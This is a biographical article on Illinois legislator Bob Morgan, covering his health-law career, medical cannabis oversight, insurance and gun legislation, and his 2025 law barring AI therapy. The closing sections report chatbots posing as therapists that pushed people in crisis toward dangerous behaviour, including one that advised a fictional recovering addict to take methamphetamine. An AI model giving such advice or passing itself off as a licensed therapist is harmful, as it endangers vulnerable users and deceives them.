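# Bob Morgan: the career of an Illinois health-care lawyer and state representative

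## From law school to the state's health agencies, 1998–2018

Bob Morgan is a health-care lawyer and Democratic politician who has served in the Illinois House of Representatives since January 2019. He represents the 58th District, in Chicago's North Shore suburbs. The Illinois General Assembly's page *Bob Morgan (D)* lists him as Assistant Majority Leader and Floor Whip, and he chairs the House committee on licences for the health professions. In 2025 he sponsored the Illinois law that bars AI from providing therapy. Before his election he spent about five years as a lawyer in state government, where he worked on the Affordable Care Act (ACA), the 2010 federal health-insurance law, and coordinated the state's first medical cannabis programme.

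The House has 118 members, one for each district, and together with the Senate it makes up the General Assembly, the state legislature. Each numbered Assembly lasts two years; the 104th runs from January 2025 to January 2027. The member who files a bill is its chief sponsor and steers it through the legislature. The bill goes first to the Rules Committee, which may keep it or send it to a committee for its subject, such as Insurance or Judiciary. If the subject committee approves the bill, the full House debates it and votes. The Senate then follows much the same steps, and if the bill passes and the governor signs it, it becomes a numbered Public Act. Bills that miss a deadline go back to the Rules Committee, and many die there without anyone having voted against them. Members may keep other jobs, and Morgan does. The law firm Benesch lists him among its health-care attorneys.

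Morgan studied political science at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from 1998 to 2002 and law at Northern Illinois University from 2002 to 2005. From 2006 to 2009 he worked as a health-care attorney at Murer Consultants. He entered state government in 2010 as deputy general counsel for employee benefits at Central Management Services. In 2011 he moved to the governor's office as associate general counsel, and in 2013 to the Illinois Department of Public Health (IDPH) as general counsel, its chief lawyer. He left state government in 2015 and was then special counsel at the Chicago law firm Much Shelist until 2019.

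Two candidate databases, Vote Smart and BallotReady's *Bob Morgan*, give the same years for all these posts, though both may have got them from Morgan himself. Other records support the later dates. WTTW, Chicago's public television station, introduced him as IDPH's general counsel in April 2014, and Peoria Public Radio's *Medical marijuana coordinator to step down* (2015) gave his departure date as 6 May. His law school's article, NIU College of Law's *Morgan (’05) Sworn In as Illinois State Representative*, still placed him at Much Shelist in January 2019, and Benesch's *Bob Morgan mentioned in Illinois Playbook* (2019) records his move to Benesch a month later.

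According to *Bob Morgan*, a profile by Run for Something, Morgan had held outreach posts in political campaigns as well as working in government. He worked for Barack Obama's campaign in Florida in 2008 and for the campaign of Pat Quinn, the Democratic governor he later served. Run for Something endorsed Morgan in 2020.

### Carrying out the Affordable Care Act

Morgan joined the governor's office a year after Congress passed the ACA, when the states still had to do most of the practical work. The law expanded coverage partly through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes that the federal and state governments fund jointly, and partly through subsidised private policies sold on an online marketplace. Illinois had to make separate decisions about each.

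Medicaid had generally excluded adults under 65 who had no disability and no dependent children, however poor they were. The ACA opened it to adults with incomes up to 138 per cent of the federal poverty level, or $15,856 a year for a single person in 2013. In June 2012 the US Supreme Court left each state free to refuse the expansion, so Illinois needed its own law. Cook County's *Governor Quinn Enacts Largest Increase in Health Care Coverage in State History* names State Senator Heather Steans and Representative Sara Feigenholtz as the sponsors. Senate Bill 26 passed the House by 63 votes to 55, three more than a bare majority, and the Senate by 39 to 20, according to Nelson (2013), in *AARP Applauds Passage Of Medicaid Expansion, Urges Governor To Sign*.

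Quinn signed the bill on 22 July 2013, and coverage began the following January. The federal government would pay the full cost of covering newly eligible people for three years, then a share that fell in steps to 90 per cent. The state's Medicaid agency expected $12 billion in extra federal money between 2014 and 2020 and $573 million in state costs, according to the Civic Federation's *Governor Signs Bill to Expand Medicaid in Illinois* (2013).

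The state had more trouble setting up its insurance marketplace. Supporters of the ACA wanted Illinois to run its own, and in 2011 Quinn signed a law that declared this intention and set up a committee to study it, but the bill to create the exchange stalled. In July 2012, Northern Public Radio reported, the governor's aides conceded that the state could not meet a November deadline for a plan and would share the work with the federal government for the first year. Illinois took responsibility for overseeing insurers' plans and helping people enrol. KFF's *State Marketplace Profiles* (2013) describes how the state issued guidelines for insurers, recommended a benchmark package of benefits and granted $27 million to 44 community organisations whose staff would guide applicants. Enrolment opened on 1 October 2013 under the name Get Covered Illinois.

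A profile in the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin credits Morgan with overseeing every legal issue in the state's implementation of the ACA while he was in the governor's office, and his law school calls him the state's lead health-care attorney. Both accounts are favorable and were written years later, but they fit the dates. The state retreated from running its own marketplace during his time there, and the Medicaid bill appears to have been drafted then too, though the available dates give only the year. Neither account identifies a particular legal question that he settled. Michael Gelder, Quinn's senior adviser on health care, and Cristal Thomas, a deputy governor, explained the marketplace decision to the press.

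His biographies credit him with more. NewDEAL Leaders' *Bob Morgan* calls him "instrumental" in securing health insurance for over 650,000 Illinois residents but does not explain the number. NIU College of Law ties it to the Medicaid expansion, and it seems to come from enrolment counts. The expansion had 468,000 enrollees in September 2014, 540,877 at the end of that year and about 648,000 in May 2016, the last according to the Illinois Policy Institute's *Illinois’ Medicaid expansion enrollment continues to climb, putting vulnerable at risk*. The Civic Federation's *A Review of Medicaid Expansion in Illinois under the Affordable Care Act* (2017) gives just over 637,000 for June 2016. Such totals change because Medicaid can cover people retroactively.

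The 650,000 figure is therefore roughly the number of newly eligible adults on Medicaid in mid-2016, a year after Morgan left his state job. *Governor Quinn Announces Successful First Year of Affordable Care Act Enrollment* (State of Illinois, 2014) gives a similar total, 685,000, from his time there, but that includes 217,000 people who bought private plans. The 650,000 reflects the combined work of Congress, the General Assembly, the Medicaid agency and enrolment workers. State government had planned for far fewer, with a forecast of 342,000 by the end of 2017. The evidence seems to support little more than Run for Something's wording, that Morgan's work on state legislation "helped ensure" the coverage.

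The Illinois Policy Institute, which opposed the expansion, saw the number as a sign that the programme was out of control. It argued that the federal formula would tempt the state to cut traditional Medicaid first, because each dollar cut there would save the state far more than a dollar cut from the expansion, while more than 18,000 people with intellectual and developmental disabilities were on a waiting list. The formula did create that incentive, but the Civic Federation found that newly eligible patients cost the state nothing through 2016 and put the state's share for the 2017 budget year at about $60 million. The expansion has lasted, with 716,439 people enrolled in September 2025, according to the Illinois Department of Healthcare and Family Services' *Affordable Care Act (ACA) Enrollment by Age, Race Gender through September 2025* (2026).

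### The medical cannabis pilot programme

Morgan was the public face of the cannabis programme, so his part in it is much easier to trace. On 1 August 2013 Quinn signed the Compassionate Use of Medical Cannabis Pilot Program Act, sponsored by Representative Lou Lang, a Democrat from Skokie. The act took effect on 1 January 2014 for four years (Illinois Department of Public Health, *Annual Progress Report*, 2015) and let people with certain debilitating conditions register with the state to obtain cannabis. Quinn appointed Morgan to coordinate the agencies that would carry it out, a job he held alongside his post at IDPH. IDPH would register patients, the Department of Agriculture would license growers, and the Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) would license dispensaries.

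The first task was to write rules for medical marijuana. The first draft, in January 2014, drew objections from prospective patients. They would pay $150 a year for a card, plus the cost of fingerprinting for a police background check. A passage on firearms seemed to stop cardholders from keeping a gun licence. In the Daily Herald's *Proposed medical marijuana rules unveiled*, a veteran with multiple sclerosis said he felt the state was trampling on his constitutional rights. The Marijuana Policy Project, a lobbying group, asked for a fee of $75 and argued that state law did not require any warning about guns.

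The agencies gave way on much of this. In April they cut the fee to $100, or $50 for veterans and disabled people, and deleted the firearms section, according to the Associated Press' *Illinois Medical Marijuana Rules Drop Gun Language*. Morgan defended the result in the Illinois Department of Public Health's *Proposed Rules for Compassionate Use of Medical Cannabis* (2014), noting that the public had been able to comment before the rules went to legislators and promising "the nation's strictest safeguards" against abuse. A legislative committee approved the rules in July.

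Would-be growers still did not know how they could lawfully get seeds, and the criteria for scoring their applications did not yet exist. Morgan said he hoped to have the criteria within 30 days, according to Capitol Fax's *Another step forward on medical marijuana* (2014). He also predicted that there would be thousands of patients in the first year, "hopefully tens of thousands", KSL reported.

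Medical cannabis registration opened on 2 September 2014. Five weeks later, about 6,300 people had started an application but only about 800 had completed one, according to the State of Illinois' *Patients Continue to Apply for Medical Cannabis Registration* (2014).

Businesses showed more interest than patients. The state offered 21 licences for cultivation centres and 60 for dispensaries, and took applications for two weeks in September. Northern Public Radio (2014) first reported 158 applications to grow and 211 to sell. The non-refundable fees, $25,000 per grower and $5,000 per dispensary, had already brought in about $5 million. A later official count, reported in the Lincoln Daily News' *State receives more than 350 applications* (2014), was 159 and 217, or more than seven applications for each cultivation licence. In the Washington Examiner's *350-plus apply for Illinois marijuana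 businesses*, Morgan said the volume would let the state choose the most qualified applicants.

Reviewers scored the applications without seeing applicants' names. Quinn had promised licences by the end of 2014, and around Christmas the agencies sent him recommendations for 18 growers and 56 dispensaries. Quinn, who had lost the November election to Bruce Rauner, a Republican, awarded no licences in his remaining few weeks in office.

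Emails later released by Rauner's administration and summarised in NBC Chicago's *Documents* show Morgan pressing for a decision. He wrote to the governor's spokesman that it "would be great" to be able to promise the awards within a week. With seven days left, he sent three draft announcements: one named the winning growers, another announced preliminary choices of growers and dispensaries, and a third left the final decision to Rauner. The governor's office issued none of them. On the morning of Rauner's inauguration, it told reporters that the new administration would finish the work. Quinn's spokesman later said that the governor had thought the process incomplete and had refused to rush it.

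Capitol Fax (2015) reported that, in the same documents, HealthCentral ranked first and second among the dispensary applicants on the recommended list, but someone had marked it as disqualified. Its lobbyist was Jack Lavin, Quinn's former chief of staff. A strip-club owner's bid was marked "hold". The lists gave no reasons for these marks. There may have been good ones, but a process that hides applicants' names and then strikes some of them out once the names are known invites suspicion, whoever made the marks.

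When Rauner took office, he dismissed a number of state employees but kept Morgan "for now", as his spokesman put it in an article quoted in *Rauner to keep med-mar coordinator in place* (Miller, 2015). Lang called keeping him an excellent choice. Rauner also ordered a legal review, and his general counsel, Jason Barclay, published its findings on 2 February 2015. *Rauner administration devises med-mar path* (Miller, 2015) reproduces them in full.

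Barclay found that the reviewers had shut some applicants out by imposing minimum scores that the law did not provide for. The agencies had examined applicants' character and fitness only after the blind scoring and had disqualified several without clear standards or a chance to reply. They had also limited each company to one growing licence, although the Department of Agriculture's rules seemed to allow three. After consulting the attorney general, Barclay thought the decisions would quite likely fail in court.

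Rauner kept the scores but changed how the state used them. He dropped the minimum scores, let a company win up to three growing licences, and awarded each district's licence to the top scorer unless it faced disqualification, in which case it would learn the reasons and could contest them. He licensed 18 growers and 52 dispensaries the same day and held back eight districts for further review, according to the Associated Press' *Rauner issues medical marijuana licenses after review*. His process was also flawed, because he issued the licences before any national criminal check on the winners, as CBS News' *Rauner Issued Medical Marijuana Licenses Before FBI Background Checks* pointed out.

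It is hard to say how far Morgan was responsible for this. He coordinated the process that Barclay criticized, but Barclay blamed the Quinn administration as a whole and named no official, and the emails leave little doubt that the governor caused the final delay. Rauner's lawyers also chose to rely on the scores despite strong political reasons to start again, which counts somewhat in Morgan's favor. Janice Bonneville, one of Morgan's supervisors in state government, later told the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin that he had spent hours persuading opposing parties to agree.

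Morgan left for private practice that May and said he was confident in the programme's future. At Much Shelist he continued to work with the cannabis industry, in Illinois and in newer markets such as Maryland and Hawaii. He was therefore hardly neutral when he told Schroyer (2016), in *The Viability of Illinois’ Medical Marijuana Program*, that the state had licensed some of the best applicants in the country. He admitted that patient numbers were low, which he attributed to Illinois not accepting post-traumatic stress disorder or chronic pain, the condition that brings in most patients in other states. An advisory board had twice recommended a longer list of qualifying conditions, but the health department, his old employer, had resisted. Morgan expected any change to come from legislators, and he was sure that the programme would continue beyond its expiry date at the end of 2017.

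By January 2019, the program had helped more than 35,000 people, according to NIU College of Law, which listed post-traumatic stress among their conditions.

Morgan also did volunteer legal work in these years. He told Robert Nagler Miller, in *Bob Morgan–2014*, that he had just landed at O'Hare airport in 2017 when the federal ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries took effect, and that he joined the volunteer lawyers there who won the release of 63 detained people.

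## Election and the first three terms, 2018–2024

Morgan's main reason for running for office was the travel ban that had taken him to O'Hare's terminals in 2017, according to the Daily Herald's *What's driving the candidates in 58th state House race*. He announced his candidacy on 1 June that year, when Illinois had gone more than 700 days without a state budget. Another Democrat, Scott Drury of Highwood, held the seat and was thinking of running for governor. According to Miller's *Drury gets primary opponent* (2017), Drury said he was disappointed that Morgan was open to voting for Michael Madigan, the long-serving House speaker. Morgan answered that he had not mentioned Madigan, and in 2020 he opposed Madigan's re-election as speaker.

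Morgan never faced Drury, who ran for attorney general instead and lost that primary in March 2018, according to Ballotpedia's *Scott Drury*. Morgan ran unopposed in the Democratic primary for the House seat and received 12,194 votes. Cindy Masover won the Republican primary but then withdrew, so party leaders chose Rick Lesser, a lawyer from Lake Bluff, to replace her, according to the Daily Herald's *Lake Bluff's Lesser to run in 58th District*.

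On his fundraising page, *Bob Morgan for State Representative (IL-58)*, Morgan promised to fight for immigrants' rights, access to health care, including abortion, and a budget that supported human services and public universities. Lesser said he was running because the state's population was shrinking. In *Endorsement*, the Daily Herald called Morgan a "smart centrist Democrat" but backed Lesser, citing his experience in local government and his urgency about property taxes and pensions.

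The district favoured Morgan, as Hillary Clinton had won it by 40 points in 2016, though Capitol Fax's *Two candidates who deserve notice… and respect* (2018) warned that it could be "a bit 'swingy'" in down-ballot races. Morgan beat Lesser by 29,974 votes to 16,998, or 63.8 per cent to 36.2, a much smaller margin than Clinton's. He took his seat on 9 January 2019 and named health-care costs, property taxes and gun violence as his priorities, according to Illinois House Democrats' *Morgan to Focus on Health Care Protections, Property Tax Relief, Gun Safety* (2019).

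Morgan has won re-election easily since then. According to Ballotpedia's *Bob Morgan (Illinois)*, he ran unopposed in 2020, then won 70.2 per cent of the vote against Mike Clark in 2022 and 67.9 per cent against Carl Lambrecht in 2024. Clark reached the ballot with 450 write-in votes in the Republican primary. The results list no opponent for Morgan in any Democratic primary.

### Health insurance and medical debt

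Morgan's first large proposal drew on his years as a health lawyer. House Bill 815 of 2019, the Freedom from Aggressive Insurance Increases Review Act, would have set up an independent Health Insurance Rate Review Board. Insurers would have had to file their current and proposed premiums with the board, which could have approved or rejected them after public notice and hearings. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB0815* describes the board as "quasi-judicial", meaning it would decide cases much as a court does. The bill did not pass the House.

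He tried again in January 2021 with a more modest version, House Bill 146, which dropped the new board and gave the decision to the existing Department of Insurance. The bill covered only individual and small-group policies written under the ACA, and it required the department to reject any increase that was unreasonable in relation to the benefits, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB0146* (2021).

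Rate review succeeded later, in bills that other members led. In May 2023 the Senate passed House Bill 2296, which required the state to review and approve changes in premiums. Senator Laura Fine sponsored it there, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Senator Fine Passes Rate Review Legislation* (2023). A year later Representative Anna Moeller's Healthcare Protection Act again included a review process in which insurers would have to justify increases. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5395* lists Morgan fourth among its many House sponsors. Morgan had argued for rate review early, but the later legislation left out the independent board that had distinguished his first bill.

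Morgan told Robert Nagler Miller that during the coronavirus pandemic he "worked very closely" to make sure that insurance covered telemedicine visits. He did not name a bill, so it is unclear how much he contributed to the change.

A bill that became law under Morgan's name dealt with a side effect of an earlier reform. Drug manufacturers often give patients cards or coupons that pay part of the price of an expensive medicine. Some insurers accepted the coupons but refused to count their value towards the deductible, the amount a patient must pay each year before the insurer starts to pay. This practice is called a copay accumulator.

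Suppose a plan has a $3,000 deductible and the patient needs a drug that costs $1,000 a month. The manufacturer's card pays $900 of each purchase, up to $2,700 a year, and the patient pays the other $100. If the card's payments count toward the deductible, the patient meets it after three months, having spent $300. Under a copay accumulator, only the patient's own $300 counts. The card has run out by then, so the patient must pay the remaining $2,700 as well, for a total of $3,000. The pharmacy has collected $5,700 before the insurer pays anything.

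Illinois banned the practice in House Bill 465, which Representative Greg Harris and Senator Andy Manar sponsored. AIDS Foundation Chicago welcomed the ban because people with HIV and other chronic diseases depend on such cards. But the ban conflicted with federal tax law, which lets people with certain high-deductible plans save for medical costs in a tax-free health savings account only if the plan does not start paying too early. If a coupon counts as the patient's own spending, the plan may start paying before the patient has personally paid the full deductible, and the patient may lose the right to use the account.

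Morgan's House Bill 4433 exempted these plans from the ban where it would have that result, as the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4433* (2022) explains. The House passed the bill on 3 March 2022 and the Senate on 30 March, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 22 April, according to Plural Policy's *Ins-Health Care/Cost Sharing* (2022). In Illinois House Democrats' *State Rep. Bob Morgan's Health Savings Account Bill Becomes Law* (2022), Morgan presented it as cutting red tape that raised costs. That description is fair for people who would otherwise have lost a tax benefit, but a patient with one of these plans and a costly drug, like the one in the example, could again have to pay much of the $3,000.

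Medical debt relief reached far more people. House Bill 5290, passed in spring 2024, created a pilot programme that uses state money to buy and cancel patients' medical debts through a non-profit organisation. Hospitals and collection agencies expect to recover very little of their oldest unpaid bills, so they will sell them for a small fraction of the amount owed.

By November 2024 the programme had cleared $72 million of medical debt for more than 52,000 people, or nearly $1,400 each (Szalinski, 2024, *Illinois medical debt relief program erases $72M of debt thus far*). The governor's office later said that every dollar spent cleared $170 of debt (FOX 32 Chicago, *Illinois slashes $220M in medical debt for 170K residents*). At that rate, the first $72 million would have cost the state a little over $420,000. The total had passed $1 billion by February 2026 (Citizen Newspaper Group, *Gov.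 Pritzker Announces Over $1 Billion in Medical Debt Relief for Illinoisans*).

The low price is also a reason to treat the large totals with caution, since a seller who accepts less than a cent on the dollar hardly expected to collect the debt. The Lincoln Daily News' *Taxpayers to cover millions in medical debt of thousands of Illinois residents* cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study which found that debt relief had, on average, no effect on people's access to credit, their use of credit or their financial distress. It also made them somewhat less likely to pay their other medical bills. Representative Chris Miller, a Republican, objected to the $10 million set aside for the programme, saying "Illinois is broke", though actual spending was much lower at first. Freedom from a collector's calls may help patients in ways that credit records do not show, but the $72 million is the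 face value of the bills and is a poor measure of how much better off the patients were.

Morgan shares credit for the medical debt relief with other Democrats. Illinois House Democrats' *Morgan-Backed Initiative Erases Medical Debt for 52,000 Illinoisans* (2024) calls him "integral" to passing the bill. Illinois House Democrats' *Ammons-Led Program Advancing Health Equity Erases Medical Debt for 52,000 Illinoisans* (2024), released the same day, uses the same sentence about Representative Carol Ammons, and *Avelar-Backed Medical Debt Package Delivers Relief for 52,000 Illinoisans* names a third Democrat, Dagmara Avelar, as a sponsor.

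### The assault weapons ban

On 4 July 2022 a gunman opened fire on the Independence Day parade in Highland Park, in Morgan's district, killing seven people and injuring dozens. He fired 83 shots in about 40 seconds from an AR-15-style semi-automatic rifle, using three 30-round magazines. Morgan was at the parade and had to run for his life, according to Meisel (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Illinois' ban on assault weapons, high-capacity magazines*.

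Morgan then led the effort to ban such weapons. NewDEAL Leaders lists him as chair of the Firearm Safety Reform Working Group, one of the groups House Democrats use to negotiate major bills among themselves, outside the formal committees. The effort led to the Protect Illinois Communities Act, and Capitol Fax's *7th Circuit Court of Appeals says state has strong likelihood of success* (2023) names Morgan as its chief sponsor. Democrats and a few Republicans passed it in January 2023, in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the start of a new General Assembly. Pritzker quickly signed it into law as Public Act 102-1116.

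The act makes it a crime to manufacture, sell, deliver, buy or possess assault weapons and large-capacity magazines. A grandfather clause lets people who already lawfully owned them keep them, according to the court opinion quoted in Miller's *Appeals court upholds Illinois assault weapons ban* (2026). The limit is 10 rounds for rifle magazines and 15 for handgun magazines, according to Cat Outdoors' *The Seventh Circuit Upheld Illinois' AR-15 Ban*.

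Gun owners and gun-rights groups sued almost at once. They rely on the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, and on two Supreme Court decisions. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Court struck down a ban on handguns. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), it ruled that a gun law must fit the nation's historical tradition of firearm regulation. To defend a ban after *Bruen*, a state has to show that earlier legislatures restricted weapons in a similar way and for similar reasons, and evidence that the ban saves lives is not enough.

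Most of the early rulings favored the state. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2023. One federal trial court suspended the law and two refused to, and that November the 7th Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers Illinois, held that the challengers were unlikely to win. Judge Michael Brennan dissented, objecting in a passage quoted by CBS News that the act went "far beyond the prohibition of 'assault rifles'" and reached many common handguns and shotguns. One of the cases, *Barnett v. Raoul*, went to a full trial in southern Illinois. In late 2024 the judge found much of the act unconstitutional, decided that the rest could not stand without those parts, and ordered the state to stop enforcing any of it. The ban remained in effect while the state appealed.

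On 9 July 2026 the 7th Circuit reversed that judgment by two to one. Judge Amy St. Eve wrote for the majority. She found the state's broadest argument, that the law protects Illinois communities, too general to pass the historical test, because it could justify almost any restriction. She accepted a narrower argument, that legislatures have long restricted weapons that pose a special danger. Her main example was the Bowie knife, a large fighting knife that became popular in the 1830s. Several legislatures responded by banning people from carrying it, and some banned its sale. St. Eve compared the AR-15 with the army's M-16, which *Heller* suggests governments may ban, and found that the two fire identical bullets at about the same velocity. The 7th Circuit Court of Appeals (2026) confined its reasoning to AR-15s and 30-round rifle magazines, so the opinion gives less support to the act's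 other restrictions.

Brennan dissented again, writing that Americans had "overwhelmingly chosen" the AR-15 and that no tradition allows a government to prohibit firearms that people commonly own for self-defence. Much of the dispute is about whether common use protects a weapon. The challengers read *Heller* to mean that arms in common use cannot be banned, and they note that the AR-15 is the best-selling type of gun after handguns. Lawyers for Cook County, which has its own ban, reply that such a rule would push every state to outlaw new weapons before they became popular. It seems odd for a constitutional right to depend on how fast a product sells, but the majority's test also has a problem. *Heller* protects handguns even though they are dangerous, so judges must decide how much danger counts as special.

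The Supreme Court may soon settle the matter. A week before the 7th Circuit's ruling, the Court agreed to hear challenges to the Cook County ban and a similar Connecticut law, and it heard argument on 2 December 2026. The justices appeared closely divided, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans*. Inquisitr's *Supreme Court appears divided over AR-15 bans* (2026) cites the Associated Press's view that the result will probably depend on Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked about strict regulation as an alternative to a ban.

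The Court is not reviewing Illinois's own law, but Seidel pointed out in *Assault weapons ban case could hinge on two 2nd Amendment rulings* that a ruling against the Connecticut and Cook County bans could in effect invalidate it. Justice Clarence Thomas had already criticised the Illinois act in 2024, and the federal Justice Department has told the Court that the bans are unconstitutional. The Cook County case may be dropped because its main challenger withdrew in the autumn and the county doubts that the remaining one has the right to sue. The Court could still rule on the Connecticut law alone. Its ruling may not come until late June 2027.

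After the July ruling, Morgan said the ban had "already led to record lows of gun violence and mass shootings", without giving evidence that the law was the cause. A fall in shootings after 2023 would be consistent with his claim, but the grandfather clause let owners keep their existing rifles, so a ban on new sales would probably reduce shootings slowly.

### Law practice, cannabis and a state appointment

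Morgan has practised law at Benesch since 2019 while serving in the House, according to BallotReady. The Illinois Governmental Ethics Act requires legislators to file a public statement of economic interests every year.

Cannabis took up much of Morgan's time in his earlier state government work, but it is a small part of his legislative record. In the 2023–24 Assembly he filed House Bill 1189, on the state's medical cannabis fund. It died when the Assembly ended in January 2025, as did many of his other bills on the Illinois General Assembly's list.

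In September 2024 he joined the Illinois Guardianship and Advocacy Commission, which helps protect the rights of people with disabilities and oversees the state's public guardianship services. He is also a trustee of Equip for Equality, a disability-rights organisation.

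## Licensing health professions and limiting AI in care, 2023–2026

By September 2023 Morgan was chairing the House Health Care Licenses Committee, which reviews bills on who may practise a health profession in Illinois, what training they need and which tasks they may perform. Each profession has its own practice act, and some expire unless the legislature renews them, so the committee regularly has routine bills to review. In 2025 Morgan filed bills on dentistry, physical therapy and respiratory care. All three stalled in the House, while Senate bills with the same titles became law, according to the Illinois General Assembly. His House Bill 1365, on the licensing of therapists and counsellors, became law that August.

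He is also vice-chair of the Insurance Committee and sits on the Mental Health and Addiction Committee and the Health and Human Services Appropriations Committee, which works on the health agencies' budgets.

### The licensing backlog

IDFPR, the department that issues professional licences, was badly behind on applications by 2023. In Springfield Business Journal's *A backlog of licensing applications*, the head of the state nurses' association described advanced practice nurses who lost jobs because they had to wait "a year to 18 months" for a licence. Eight employees were processing licences for 80 health-related professions.

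Morgan held a hearing on 27 September. Mario Treto Jr., IDFPR's secretary, told the committee that demand had risen 15 per cent since 2019 and that the department had processed more than 103,800 licences and renewals in 2022 with software from the 1990s. Staff could not add new kinds of application to the online system, so counsellors and social workers still applied on paper. Representative William Hauter, an anaesthesiologist and the committee's leading Republican, suggested that IDFPR at least send applicants a receipt, but Treto said the software could not do that. A plan to buy a new system jointly with other agencies had fallen through two days before the hearing. Morgan asked for monthly progress reports (Szalinski, 2023, *Lawmakers seek answers on long delays for professional licenses, but find few*).

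Six weeks later both chambers unanimously passed Morgan's House Bill 2394. He said it would let IDFPR renew licences in batches for people who had waited "up to six to eight months" (Meisel and Raju, 2023, *Lawmakers pass bill aimed at modernizing professional licensing in Illinois*). The bill became Public Act 103-0568 on 8 December 2023.

The act directed the secretary to postpone expiry dates by up to one renewal period for groups of licence holders who would otherwise suffer undue hardship, and to waive their late fees. It also exempted the software purchase from most of the state's procurement code. IDFPR had 90 days to sign a contract and another 90 to begin installing the system. These powers ended after a year, according to the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2394*.

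The new system, called CORE, opened in October 2024 for clinical psychologists, music therapists and nail technicians. At a follow-up hearing on 12 March 2025, officials told Morgan's committee that IDFPR had issued 120,933 licences in 2024, almost 14 per cent more than the previous record. They also said its call centre was receiving nearly 40 per cent fewer calls. In Aubrey (2025), *Illinois department streamlines online licensing system*, Morgan said he was "hard pressed to think of a turnaround like this".

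The improvement seems real, but the software can explain little of the 2024 record, because it covered only three occupations and only for the last months of the year. The procedural changes officials also mentioned probably mattered more. IDFPR had 95 licence types on CORE when it finished the second of six phases, and it planned to complete the system by August 2026. Illinois Senate Republicans' *IDFPR Continues Rollout of New Online Licensing System* later reported 131 professions, with the third phase still under way.

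### The AI therapy law

Licensing laws reserve certain work for qualified people and let the state penalise anyone else who does it. A chatbot that presents itself as a therapist can look like unlicensed practice, so the subject fell within the remit of Morgan's committee. In 2024 the committee held a joint hearing on AI with the Insurance Committee. Experts there warned against the idea that AI could be "a cheaper alternative to expert medical care", according to IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025).

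IDFPR and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers worked with legislators on the bill that followed. Morgan already knew the association well. Its lobbyist, Kyle Hillman, had testified about licensing delays at the 2023 hearing, and the chapter had thanked Morgan for House Bill 2394 in Capitol Fax's *‘Rare’ solution heralded* (2023). According to Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*, the association took up AI after a growing number of people reported talking to AI therapists they had believed were human.

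In a statement quoted in NewDEAL Leaders' *Illinois Representative Bob Morgan Regulates AI Use in Mental Health*, Morgan argued that chatbots posing as therapists had pushed people in crisis toward "dangerous, even lethal, behaviors". The best-known example is a chatbot that advised a recovering addict to take "a small hit of meth" to get through the week. The addict was fictional, so the case shows that a chatbot can give terrible advice but not how often real patients receive it. The bill's supporters also had an economic interest, though that does not make the safety argument wrong. IDFPR listed protecting therapists' jobs among the law's benefits, and a professional association has reason to favour a rule that keeps cheaper competitors out.

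Morgan filed House Bill 1806 on 27 January 2025. His committee approved it 14–0 on 12 March, the same day as the follow-up hearing on licensing. The House passed it 105–0 on 7 April. Ram Villivalam sponsored it in the Senate, which changed the definition of AI and passed the bill 56–0 on 22 May. The House accepted the change 112–0, with one member voting present, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025). Pritzker signed the bill on 1 August, and it took effect immediately. Some accounts, including Taft's *New Illinois Law Restricts AI Use in Therapy Sessions*, give the date as 4 August, when IDFPR announced the signing.

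The main rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

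A second set of rules covers licensed therapists. They may use AI for office work such as scheduling and billing, and for some tasks closer to treatment, such as keeping therapy notes or finding referrals, but they remain fully responsible for the results. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states.

A therapist who wants to use software to transcribe sessions and draft notes must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and must get written consent. A clause in general terms of use does not count as consent. The software may then write the notes. It may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may not flag that the client sounded depressed or send the client coping advice between sessions.

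Morgan's amendments added the ban on detecting emotions and removed physicians from the definition of a licensed professional. The second change was presumably meant to leave psychiatrists' use of AI to other laws. But its careless wording, read literally, seems to bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, because the main rule allows only "licensed professionals" to conduct it. Nobody is likely to enforce it that way.

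IDFPR enforces the act. It can investigate any suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done and the circumstances.

Morgan's campaign, Bob Morgan for Illinois, says in *Illinois Becomes First State to Ban AI Therapists* that Illinois was the first state to outlaw standalone AI therapy. The claim is doubtful because Utah and Nevada had already passed laws limiting AI therapy (MindSite News, *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois*, 2025), and Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counts Nevada's law as a ban. Ruder also lists Illinois, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. President Donald Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but Illinois and others have continued to regulate it, according to Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

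### Objections and enforcement

The most serious objection to the law is that many people cannot get a human therapist. Illinois has a shortage of mental health professionals, and supporters of AI therapy say it could help meet the need. They can point to promising results from a clinical trial in which 106 patients used an app called Therabot. Critics reply that chatbots cannot handle the subtleties of psychological care, and Stanford researchers have warned of "significant risks", according to Ohio House's *Lawmakers Advance New Limits on Mental Health Chatbots*.

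Morgan has answered that residents can still use "many helpful, therapeutic relaxation and calming apps". That is a weak answer for someone who needs treatment, since the law bars apps from offering it even if they perform well in trials. Faster licensing is a better answer because it puts qualified therapists to work sooner, but it only helps people who have already trained. The evidence on AI therapy is still thin on both sides, since a trial of 106 people is too small to show that a product is safe for the public and a few alarming conversations don't prove that every product is dangerous.

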